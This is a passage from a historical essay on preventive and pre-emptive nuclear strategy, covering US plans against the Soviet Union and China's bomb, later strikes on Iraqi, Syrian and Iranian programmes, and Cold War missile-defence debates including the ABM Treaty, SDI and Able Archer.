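On 19 September, Taylor gave Kennedy a summary and sent Lemnitzer a list of questions, which Burr believes reflected the president's own concerns. They included whether a limited first strike was feasible, whether the United States could leave out cities or China, and how it would cope with a false alarm. Kennedy met the commander of the bomber force, General Thomas Power, the next day. The surviving record mentions no discussion of Kaysen's plan. Power doubted the new estimate that the Soviet Union had only about 20 ICBM pads, but he said that if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the key Soviet targets. That was closer to the old argument for acting early than anything in Kaysen's paper.

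Lemnitzer replied to the questions in October. He defended SIOP-62 and promised more flexibility in its successor. He did not object to striking first, since American plans already included pre-emption. But he offered no limited version of a first strike, and Kennedy still had no alternative to the massive plan.

The study appalled some of Kennedy's civilian advisers, including his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and the National Security Council aide Marcus Raskin, who criticised Kaysen for proposing it. In 1986 Kaysen answered that he and Harry Rowen, his collaborator in the Pentagon, had made "a back of the envelope calculation" to see what such a plan would look like, and had never thought it a good idea to carry it out. He accepted that making a plan can be the first step towards using it, but he thought his critics had overlooked another risk, that a government whose only plan is a huge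 one may be more likely to carry it out. By then he was no longer sure that the problem had any sensible answer.

The 1961 record supports Kaysen on the main point, since he recommended that the Joint Chiefs study a first strike and did not recommend carrying one out. But he was less detached than he remembered. He told Taylor, "We should be prepared to initiate general war by our own first strike," and attached a draft request for the study that either Taylor or the president could send.

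The American Prospect makes a stronger claim about the same summer. It published a record of a National Security Council meeting in July at which military and intelligence leaders gave Kennedy an assessment of plans for a nuclear strike. The magazine interprets the record as showing that some senior air force and CIA officials believed a window of missile superiority would open in late 1963, perhaps wide enough for a successful first strike. This would be a true closing window with a specific date. But assessing when an attack might succeed is very different from proposing one, and the officials' belief is an inference that the magazine itself qualifies with "apparently". Burr's account of September is a more reliable source on Kennedy's own thinking. It describes him briefly considering a limited strike while putting more effort into making nuclear weapons unnecessary.

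In the end Kennedy used the American lead by making it public. Khrushchev withdrew his Berlin deadline on 17 October 1961. Four days later, with Kennedy's approval, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told a meeting of business leaders that the United States could see through Soviet boasts about missiles. He said American power to retaliate would make any Soviet attack an act of self-destruction. Gilpatric spoke only of second strikes, but a Soviet planner could also infer that the Americans now knew how few missiles the Soviets had, and probably where they were. In 1962 Khrushchev shipped medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to protect the island and partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

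## Plans to stop China's bomb, and later strikes on nuclear programmes

While Kennedy's advisers were planning for a war over Berlin, China was building the plants for its first atomic bomb. Mao Zedong had ordered the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped at first, but the aid agreement began to collapse in June 1959 and China continued alone. Attacking China's nuclear factories and laboratories looked easier than Kaysen's proposed raid on the Soviet bombers, because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

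The idea attracted Kennedy. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, remembered him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that officials planned for such action and that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, took a leading part. Bundy later said there had been only talk, with no serious planning.

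### What Kennedy feared

One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that China would be the United States' main antagonist from the late 1960s onwards. His officials worried that China's neighbours would accommodate it and weaken their ties with Washington, and that the United States would find it harder to intervene on behalf of its allies. They also expected India, and perhaps Japan, to want nuclear weapons.

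China could not hit the American mainland, and a first bomb would not have changed that, so the American deterrent was safe. Kennedy stood to lose influence in Asia and the freedom to fight there without nuclear danger. That would have been a much smaller loss than the domination feared in the argument for acting early.

Kennedy's intelligence agencies could not tell him when China would test a bomb. In July 1963 analysts guessed that the test might come early in 1964, or later that year or in 1965 if China met the normal difficulties. They thought China could test at any time if it had a reactor they had not discovered. They assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, as every other country's first bomb had, and mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor.

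### The options of 1963

In February 1963 Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68 and now worked at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. In April they listed options ranging from diplomacy and propaganda to a naval blockade, sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists based on Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon against a "selected" Chinese target.

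General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, nevertheless advised that overt force was unrealistic. China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it, which is a version of Fearon's commitment problem. LeMay also thought that retaliation and escalation were likely if the United States acted alone. The Chiefs wrote that Soviet co-operation might determine whether the result was escalation or a quick Chinese surrender on the issue.

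The Pentagon kept planning, and at the end of July it asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would do the most damage to the programme. The plan they finished in December needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Burr and Richelson are sure that nobody acted on the proposal, although they cite no document rejecting it.

Other officials looked for a way to attack without admitting it. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry about a June 1963 White House meeting where an "accidental drop" came up. The State Department left the passage out of its published documents.

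In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington to propose commando raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, which he said had been based more on hope than on realistic appraisal. The two governments set up a group to study the raids, but its records are not public.

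### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union, which was openly quarrelling with China, would help or at least not interfere. Averell Harriman, the diplomat who negotiated the test ban, wrote to him in January 1963 that the two powers together could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". One Pentagon official drew up a sequence of joint measures that started with Soviet persuasion and ended with American and Soviet aircraft bombing Chinese installations.

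The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, refused to discuss the matter with Bundy in May and complained about the multilateral force, an American plan to give West Germany and other allies a share in a NATO missile fleet. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the force as part of a deal on the spread of nuclear weapons, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

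In July Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China himself or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. He played down the quarrel with Beijing and predicted that a nuclear China would become "more restrained", arguing that countries without the bomb shouted the loudest. He also had a political reason to refuse, because his standing throughout the communist world would have suffered if word had leaked that he and the Americans were discussing an attack on a fellow communist state.

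### How much the bomb would change

In 1963 Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, wrote the US government's first detailed study of the likely consequences of a Chinese bomb. He concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia "for the indefinite future". He reasoned that Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack, because American weapons could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States.

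The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes Johnson's view that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry". He expected future military problems to resemble the existing ones: border probes, small wars and Chinese support for revolutionaries. He took the political effects more seriously, and wanted the United States to reassure China's neighbours and keep enough conventional forces to help them.

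The article's title overstates his influence. Burr and Richelson think Kennedy probably never saw the study, and they cannot establish whether President Lyndon Johnson, who took office after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, read more than a summary. But officials across several departments agreed with Robert Johnson, and Rusk liked his work. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff saw at once that if China was going to stay cautious, the United States had less reason to attack it.

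By October 1964, most analysts in the government expected China to be cautious. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a Pentagon paper from that month which was more pessimistic, warning that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might put 100 million American lives at risk.

In a second study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, Robert Johnson (1964) asked what an attack could achieve. At best, he wrote, it would put the known plants out of operation for four or five years. Even with photographs of the whole country, the United States could not be sure it had found every site. To stop China for longer, it would have to destroy research laboratories that looked like any other buildings, and probably kill the scientists and engineers who worked in them.

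Johnson assessed each means of attack. A conventional air raid would have to be heavy. The Nationalists' air force wasn't capable of it, and nobody would believe that they had acted without American help. The United States had no agents in China who could carry out sabotage. A team of 100 Nationalists dropped by parachute might badly damage one plant, but several plants would have to be attacked at nearly the same time. He considered covert action the most politically feasible option but doubted that it would work.

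Johnson thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would answer a conventional American air attack on its plants with nuclear weapons. Even if it already had a few bombs, it would want to keep them to deter a larger attack. It might instead strike Taiwan, or an Indian reactor if India was already in the war. Justifying the attack was a bigger problem than retaliation, because American officials had been telling the world that a Chinese bomb would not matter much.

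### September 1964

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in the desert of western China, and a test looked close. On 15 September Rusk, Bundy, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the CIA director John McCone met over lunch. They preferred to let the test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", though they would consider attacking the facilities if war broke out for other reasons. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union again about joint action. President Johnson approved all this the same day.

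According to McCone's note of the lunch, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*, Rusk told him that knowing the exact date of China's test did not matter for policy, because the test was inevitable and he knew of nothing he would do about it.

Two days later, officials who apparently had not heard of the decision held the best debate on the question. Henry Rowen, who had worked with Kaysen on the plan to attack Soviet bombers, argued for an air strike. He accepted that China would be weak and cautious for some years, but asked his colleagues to look 15 years ahead, the same length of time that had passed since the first Soviet test. By then, China might have crude intercontinental missiles, and the United States might have to spend $30 billion defending itself against them. He argued that a limited conventional attack on two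 plants would gain two to five years, and that China might prefer to say nothing if the Americans kept it secret.

Robert Johnson replied that China was much further behind than the Soviet Union had been in 1949, and that delaying its programme would only lead to a second and third attack, each harder to carry out. Walt Rostow, who headed the planning council, pointed out that the Soviet Union had behaved more cautiously in Berlin after it acquired nuclear weapons than before. Komer and Rostow also feared that the precedent might encourage Egypt to bomb Israel's nuclear facilities. Several people told Rowen that he had combined the best case for an attack with the worst case for waiting, and he cheerfully agreed.

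On 25 September Bundy made one more attempt with Dobrynin, who told him that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States. Burr and Richelson think this refusal effectively settled the matter. The president was also campaigning as the candidate of peace and was determined to keep the war in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. These reasons for restraint would have mattered less if he had shared Kennedy's view that a Chinese bomb was intolerable.

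China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. Debris in the air showed that it contained enriched uranium, which astonished American scientists. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that had been producing bomb-grade material since January. Robert Johnson, relying on the intelligence he was given, had said the plant might be impossible to complete. Chinese workers had assembled the device on 19 August at a third site, Jiuquan, so an attack on Baotou and Lanzhou in September would probably not have stopped the test. It could still have cut off material for later bombs, as Rowen wanted.

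### The Soviet soundings of 1969

Five years later it was the Soviet Union that asked about attacking China. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in March and August 1969. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official, had lunch in Washington with William Stearman of the State Department. He asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities, and what it would do if China appealed for help. Stearman said the United States would want to stay out of a war between China and the Soviet Union. American intelligence heard that Moscow was asking similar questions of communist governments in Eastern Europe.

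The Nixon administration did not encourage a Soviet attack. In early September Elliot Richardson, the deputy head of the State Department, said publicly that the United States would not exploit the Sino-Soviet quarrel but could not ignore it if it grew into a major war. Burr and Richelson note that Patrick Tyler argued in a 1999 history of American relations with China that Nixon had seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet attack.

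Historians still disagree about whether Moscow really intended to attack. Burr and Richelson leave the question open. Many others see the soundings mainly as pressure on Beijing to negotiate over the border. The timing supports this view, because the Soviet and Chinese premiers met in September and border talks began in October. It would also have been unwise for Moscow to tell so many others about a planned surprise attack. But Moscow would have had to learn what the United States would do before attacking, so the soundings are compatible with a real plan.

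China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then and had a small number of nuclear weapons, some of which might have reached cities in the Soviet Far East. It also had a vast army and population. The Soviet Union could therefore expect a longer and more dangerous war than the United States would have faced in 1964, even if its first strike went well.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israel carried out the kind of strike Kennedy had only discussed, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq did not strike back, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the raid. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a much larger programme than outsiders had suspected. The raid removed one route to a bomb but may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to find another.

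On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. American intelligence officials said the following spring that it had been a reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged that the building was very likely a reactor. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, and Syria, which denied having a reactor, did not retaliate. Rowen had expected in 1964 that China would similarly keep quiet about a secret attack. There is no sign that Syria rebuilt the reactor, which makes this the clearest success of the three cases.

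Iran was a harder target because it had several nuclear sites, some deep underground, and missiles that could reach Israel. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear plants, military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers and missiles struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

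President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early assessment that they had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon in July estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, and afterwards his inspectors could not verify where it was. Johnson had feared in 1964 that an attack would miss a plant, but the greater worry in 2025 was that the strikes had missed the enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, with aims that went well beyond its nuclear sites.

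### Do attackers avoid states that can retaliate?

States have targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested statistically which circumstances made this more likely.

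Fuhrmann and Kreps found three such conditions: the two states had fought each other before, the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or their foreign policies were far apart. Previous violent conflict had a strong effect, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result. This shows that the calculation was sound, but the size of the effect remains uncertain because there were so few attacks to study.

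Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accepted severe consequences when they believed that the other side might use a bomb or become more aggressive once it had one. The American debate over China fits this pattern. Kennedy and Rowen expected a nuclear-armed China to be dangerous and were drawn to an attack, while Robert Johnson expected it to be cautious and saw little reason for one. Israel's willingness to endure Iranian missiles in 2025 also fits, though it came well after the period studied.

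However, the retaliation in these cases was conventional. The study covers attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether the prospect of nuclear retaliation would have stopped the attackers. It also counts plans that governments considered and dropped. A government might study an attack because it felt threatened, then abandon it because it feared the response.

The cases in this section support the idea that states attack nuclear programmes whose owners cannot yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them. China had some in 1969, and the Soviet Union held back. One exception is that Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 war, when Israel already had nuclear weapons. The missiles missed, and Iraq was already under heavy attack. States also do not always attack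 a rival that lacks nuclear weapons, since the United States left China alone in 1964, when China had none.

The pattern may have another cause besides fear of nuclear retaliation. An attack on a programme is meant to prevent a first bomb, and it can't do that once the bomb exists. Johnson's paper of April 1964 explained that the United States could attack a few plants before China had a stockpile, but would afterwards need to find and destroy airfields, missile sites and the weapons themselves. He therefore thought that if the United States acted at all, it was better to act early. With AI data centres, attacking early would not avoid the risk of nuclear retaliation, because the United States and China would each be attacking a country that already had nuclear weapons.

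## Missile defence from the ABM Treaty to the Strategic Defense Initiative

President Johnson's government announced a defence against Chinese missiles three years after Henry Rowen had warned of the cost of building one. The planned system was much smaller than Rowen had feared. By then the Soviet Union was building its own missile defence around Moscow, and each superpower had reason to ask whether the other's defences might one day neutralise its deterrent.

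In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a defence that would make Soviet ballistic missiles useless. The Soviet Union had a working deterrent, and a richer rival was now promising to neutralise it, so SDI probably brought the country closer to the position described in the five premises than any other nuclear power has come.

### Why a shield can look like preparation for an attack

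Suppose a state has 200 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying the warhead it is fired at, and uses one per warhead. Its rival has 1,500 warheads. If the rival launches them all, the interceptors stop 160 on average and 1,340 arrive, so the defence hardly matters. But if the state strikes first and destroys all but 150 of the rival's warheads, it has enough interceptors to fire at every warhead launched in retaliation. On average, they stop 120 and 30 arrive.

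| Interceptors | Warheads arriving if the rival launches all 1,500 | Warheads arriving if a first strike leaves the rival 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 100 | 1,420 | 70 |
| 200 | 1,340 | 30 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 30 |

The same 200 interceptors stop about a tenth of the warheads in a full attack and four fifths of those in a weakened one. If the state had time to see which 30 warheads had got through, it could fire some of its 50 spare interceptors at them and reduce that number to about six. A shield of this size is therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits, whatever its owner intends.

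Even so, 30 warheads would be catastrophic, and a first strike could hardly destroy nine tenths of an arsenal that is largely on submarines at sea.

In the early 1980s, US intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack. But the analysts thought Soviet leaders would see "considerable value" in those defences against a retaliatory attack that a Soviet first strike had already weakened. Podvig quotes their estimate in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* (2017).

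### Kent and Thaler's measure

Glenn Kent, a retired air force general, tried to quantify the temptation to strike first. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), he explains that analysts usually judged deterrence by comparing what the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked with what it would suffer in peace, which was nothing. He objected that a leader in a crisis would instead compare striking first with waiting and perhaps being struck. He took the idea from Schelling, who had written of "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

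Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, made a start on the measure. Kent and David Thaler turned it into an index the following year in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*. They defined a state's cost in a nuclear war as

C = D_own + 0.3 × (1 − D_enemy)

where D_own is the share of its own people, industry and other valued things that the state loses, and D_enemy is the share its enemy loses. The second term counts damage the state fails to inflict. Kent and Thaler gave it a weight of 0.3 because they assumed that each side would care more about limiting its own losses. The index multiplies two ratios:

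(American cost of striking first ÷ American cost of striking second) × (Soviet cost of striking first ÷ Soviet cost of striking second)

A value of 1 means neither side gains by striking first, and a value of 0 means one side could do so without losing anything.

In an invented example with two identical states, the one that strikes first loses 75 percent and the other loses 80. The cost is 0.81 for going first and 0.875 for going second, and the index is 0.86. If striking first instead cuts the attacker's loss to 40 percent, the costs become 0.46 and 0.98 and the index falls to 0.22. The weight of 0.3 is a guess. Kent used the index to compare different forces and didn't claim that any single value was safe. He also left out panic, false information and misread intentions, which he thought nobody could quantify.

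When Kent and his colleagues applied the method to the forces of the 1980s, they found little reason for either side to strike first. How a country based its weapons mattered more than how many it had. Missile defences changed the result. Kent called a country's position "conditional survival" if its defences could stop a retaliatory attack but not a first strike, so that it could survive only by attacking first. In his worked example, each side can stop 3,800 missile warheads. The United States has 5,000 warheads, 3,000 of them safe on submarines. The Soviet Union has 7,000 warheads, including many more than the United States has that are accurate enough to destroy missile silos.

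| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads fired at the other side's silos | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Warheads that get past the defences | 1,200 | 0 |
| Warheads left for retaliation | 3,800 | 7,000 |
| Retaliatory warheads that arrive | 0 | 3,200 |

The two shields are equal, but only the Soviet Union can escape missile retaliation by attacking. If the Soviet Union waited and the United States fired all its missiles, 1,200 warheads would get through. The example leaves out bombers, which Kent thought the United States would have to rely on heavily during any build-up of defences.

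Kent and Thaler calculated the index for many combinations of defences. It was fairly high with no defences and high again when both sides had very strong ones, but between these it dropped into what they called a "sinkhole", where each side could greatly limit its losses by striking first. Kent recalled that a senior SDI official, when shown the chart, pointed near the bottom of the sinkhole and said that was where they wanted to be. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Kent and Thaler concluded that competing nationwide defences would generally erode stability. A thin defence against accidental launches or small nuclear powers might do no harm, but they judged that even the first phase planned for SDI was too large to count as thin.

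The index was also fairly high when only one side had a strong shield. The undefended side would suffer terribly whether it struck first or second, so it had no reason to hurry. But a state that expects its rival to build such a shield might want to act before the shield works. Kent and Thaler measured only the temptation created by existing forces, so their index does not capture this preventive motive.

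### Nitze's two tests

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, who was advising Reagan on arms control, said in a speech in Philadelphia that any new defence had to be survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". Cornell University Press' *No Retirement, 1989–2004* calls these two conditions the Nitze criteria.

Survivability mattered because many people expected SDI to put its weapons on satellites. Time quoted Nitze as warning that the defences would become "tempting targets" if an enemy could destroy the satellites just before launching its missiles. A vulnerable defence would give both sides a reason to act first, because the enemy could destroy it by attacking early and its owner would lose it by waiting.

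A defence is cost-effective at the margin if adding to it costs less than adding enough offence to overcome the addition. If interceptors work 80 percent of the time, a rival can offset 200 of them by adding 160 warheads. The defence is then cost-effective only if the 200 interceptors cost less than the 160 warheads and the missiles to carry them. Cheap decoys make this harder to achieve, because the defender may have to fire at them too.

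Nitze's cost test was meant to prevent an arms race, but a rival would have most reason to fear a shield that passed it. The rival could not restore its deterrent by building more missiles, as it could against a shield that failed the test.

Nitze proposed introducing defences gradually and by agreement, while both sides made deep cuts in their missiles. The *Editorial Note* on the speech, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, includes a private note by Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state. Dam wrote that Reagan regarded both SDI and deep cuts as articles of faith, but that the Soviet Union was saying SDI would force it to build more missiles.

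### McNamara's case and Kosygin's reply

American officials had gone through much of this argument in the 1960s. Kent had spent most of a year studying ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, and found that a larger attack could overwhelm any such defence for less than the defence cost. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to the same view but was under pressure to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he noted that the Soviet Union had started building one around Moscow and was deploying its own missiles in hardened silos faster than forecast the previous year. In private he predicted that each country would spend $30 to $40 billion on the competition and end up no better off.

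In June 1967 McNamara argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara later remembered Kosygin going red, striking the table and saying that defence was moral and offence immoral, but the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes Kosygin as "bemused". Kosygin had already told reporters in London in February that a system for preventing attack did not cause an arms race.

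To Kosygin, McNamara was asking the Soviet Union to leave its people exposed so that the Americans could keep threatening them. His view had a long history. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), the Soviet Union spent more on air and missile defences than on long-range offensive forces from 1945 to the early 1960s.

McNamara made his argument public in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, saying in *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) that the United States would never let another country acquire the ability to destroy its retaliatory forces. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Even if the United States launched only the forces on alert, a Soviet shield would therefore have had to stop more than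 1,800 weapons to keep the damage below that level.

McNamara expected the Soviet Union to be just as determined to protect its own deterrent. If the United States built a heavy defence, he predicted in a passage reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), Soviet leaders would be strongly motivated to add enough offensive weapons "to cancel out our defensive advantage".

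He then announced an American system anyway. The press report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* said it would cost $5 billion and was meant to stop a Chinese attack in the mid-1970s. Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, wrote that it would also give American missile silos significant protection against a Soviet attack. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, Morton Halperin called the speech the "most puzzling event" of the episode. Some people saw the system as a bargaining chip. A RAND expert quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* said that the United States had been missing a card at the top level and now held it.

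### The limits of 1972 and 1974

The United States used its missile defence programme as leverage in the arms talks that began in 1969, and Soviet leaders came to accept much of McNamara's argument. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow. The treaty banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A protocol signed in July 1974 reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the system down in 1976, within months of completing it.

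In the example above, cutting the interceptors from 200 to 100 means that 70 warheads, rather than 30, get through the shield after a first strike. In practice the limit weakened defences further, because interceptors at one site could not protect cities hundreds of miles away.

The treaty also limited how quickly either side could abandon it and build a nationwide defence. Both governments promised not to develop or test ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They agreed to place new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outwards, because large radars inland could help to guide a nationwide defence. Such radars took years to build, and satellites could photograph them. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

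Either side could legally withdraw from the ABM Treaty on six months' notice, so the treaty could not bind a government that had decided to leave. But it eased Fearon's commitment problem by giving each side time to respond. A state that saw its rival building forbidden radars would have years to add missiles before the defence could work, and so would have less reason to strike first.

### Reagan's speech and Andropov's answer

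On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked in a televised speech whether people could live securely if their safety "did not rest upon the threat of instant U.S. retaliation". He acknowledged that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like part of "an aggressive policy", and said nobody wanted that. A government paper put online by the Reagan Library (2025) describes the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as research to find out whether effective defences were possible. Another paper in the Reagan Library gives the programme's expected cost as $20 to $40 billion over ten years.

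Within days of Reagan's speech, Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor as Soviet leader, told *Pravda* that the United States was improving its offensive missiles at full speed while seeking to make Soviet retaliation impossible, and that this amounted to a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. Kosygin had called defence moral when the largest system was around Moscow, but Andropov now described an American defence in the terms McNamara had used at Glassboro.

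According to Podvig, other American weapons made the accusation plausible to Soviet officials. The United States was building missiles better able to destroy silos and was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Together, these looked to Soviet officials like a co-ordinated attempt to overturn the balance. But the Soviet government did little about SDI that year. In the third quarter of 1983, its Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, planned about 20 meetings, and none dealt with anything linked to Reagan's proposal.

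Six days after the speech, Reagan answered the charge that he wanted a first strike by suggesting that a future president could offer the Soviet Union the same defence, to prove that neither side still needed its missiles. He repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not even share milking machines.

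Reagan seems to have been sincere in offering to share missile defences with the Soviet Union, but the offer faced Fearon's commitment problem, because his successors would have had to honour it once the United States had the shield. Sharing might also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the American system, and that risk gave any later president a strong reason to back out.

### RYAN and Able Archer

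The most alarming Soviet behaviour of these years began before SDI was announced. In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack. He set up Operation RYAN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to detect the preparations. KGB officers abroad watched for lights on late in ministries, appeals for blood donors and unusual movements by officials.

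Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that many of his colleagues did not believe in the danger. They reported signs of it anyway because headquarters had asked for them, and headquarters could then treat the reports as evidence.

RYAN was an attempt to detect an imminent attack, so its motive was pre-emptive. Nitze thought pre-emption was the real danger. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* (Cornell University Press), he told the broadcaster William Buckley that he did not think Soviet leaders wanted a first strike, but he believed they would pre-empt if they feared an American one.

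From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the first of the new American missiles were due in Europe within weeks. During the exercise the Soviet air force put units in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and prepared some aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert.

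American intelligence assessments disagree about how close this came to war. An estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that some of the alarm was propaganda. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the president's intelligence advisory board rejected this conclusion, saying that some Soviet leaders may really have feared an attack and that the United States might unknowingly have put relations "on a hair trigger".

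The board also described a KGB computer model that rated Soviet strength against an American score of 100. One informant claimed that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if its rating fell below 40, and that the rating was 45 in 1984. If true, this would be direct evidence of a preventive policy, because the trigger was declining power. But a single informant's account of a computer score is weak evidence of what the Politburo would have done.

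The historian Simon Miles has since argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was still incomplete that autumn. He relies on the archives of former Soviet allies, which show no general fear of an imminent attack. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, one of the most senior Soviet officers at the time, told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not remember the exercise.

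The evidence supports a middle position. Some Soviet air units did go on alert, which is hard to explain as propaganda because few people outside the two militaries would have noticed. But the alert was limited, and nobody has found an order to prepare a general attack. Perroots's decision illustrates a danger that Kent's index leaves out. Kent argued that putting bombers on alert early in a crisis is stabilising, because a first strike would destroy fewer of them. But in November 1983 an American alert could have looked to Moscow like the last sign that RYAN was designed to detect.

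### What the Soviet archives show about SDI

Podvig reconstructed the Soviet response to SDI mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. The papers show that the Soviet government took SDI seriously and became less worried as it learned more.

Soon after Reagan's speech, the Soviet Military Industrial Commission asked a group led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess lasers and other beam weapons. The Soviet Union had abandoned its own missile-defence laser in 1978. Velikhov's group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely to be in place before about 2000.

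Soviet weapons designers still asked for a programme to match the American one. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to be ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a layered defence of its own, but the leadership did not commit to building one. Most of the projects already existed, and Podvig thinks the designers used SDI to protect their budgets.

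One of them was Skif, an anti-satellite laser weapon dating from 1976. Designers rushed to launch a test version, but after Reykjavik the government feared that weapons tests in orbit would undercut its own demand to keep such tests out of space. It cancelled the main experiments in February 1987. The spacecraft flew that May without a working weapon, and a software error kept it from reaching orbit.

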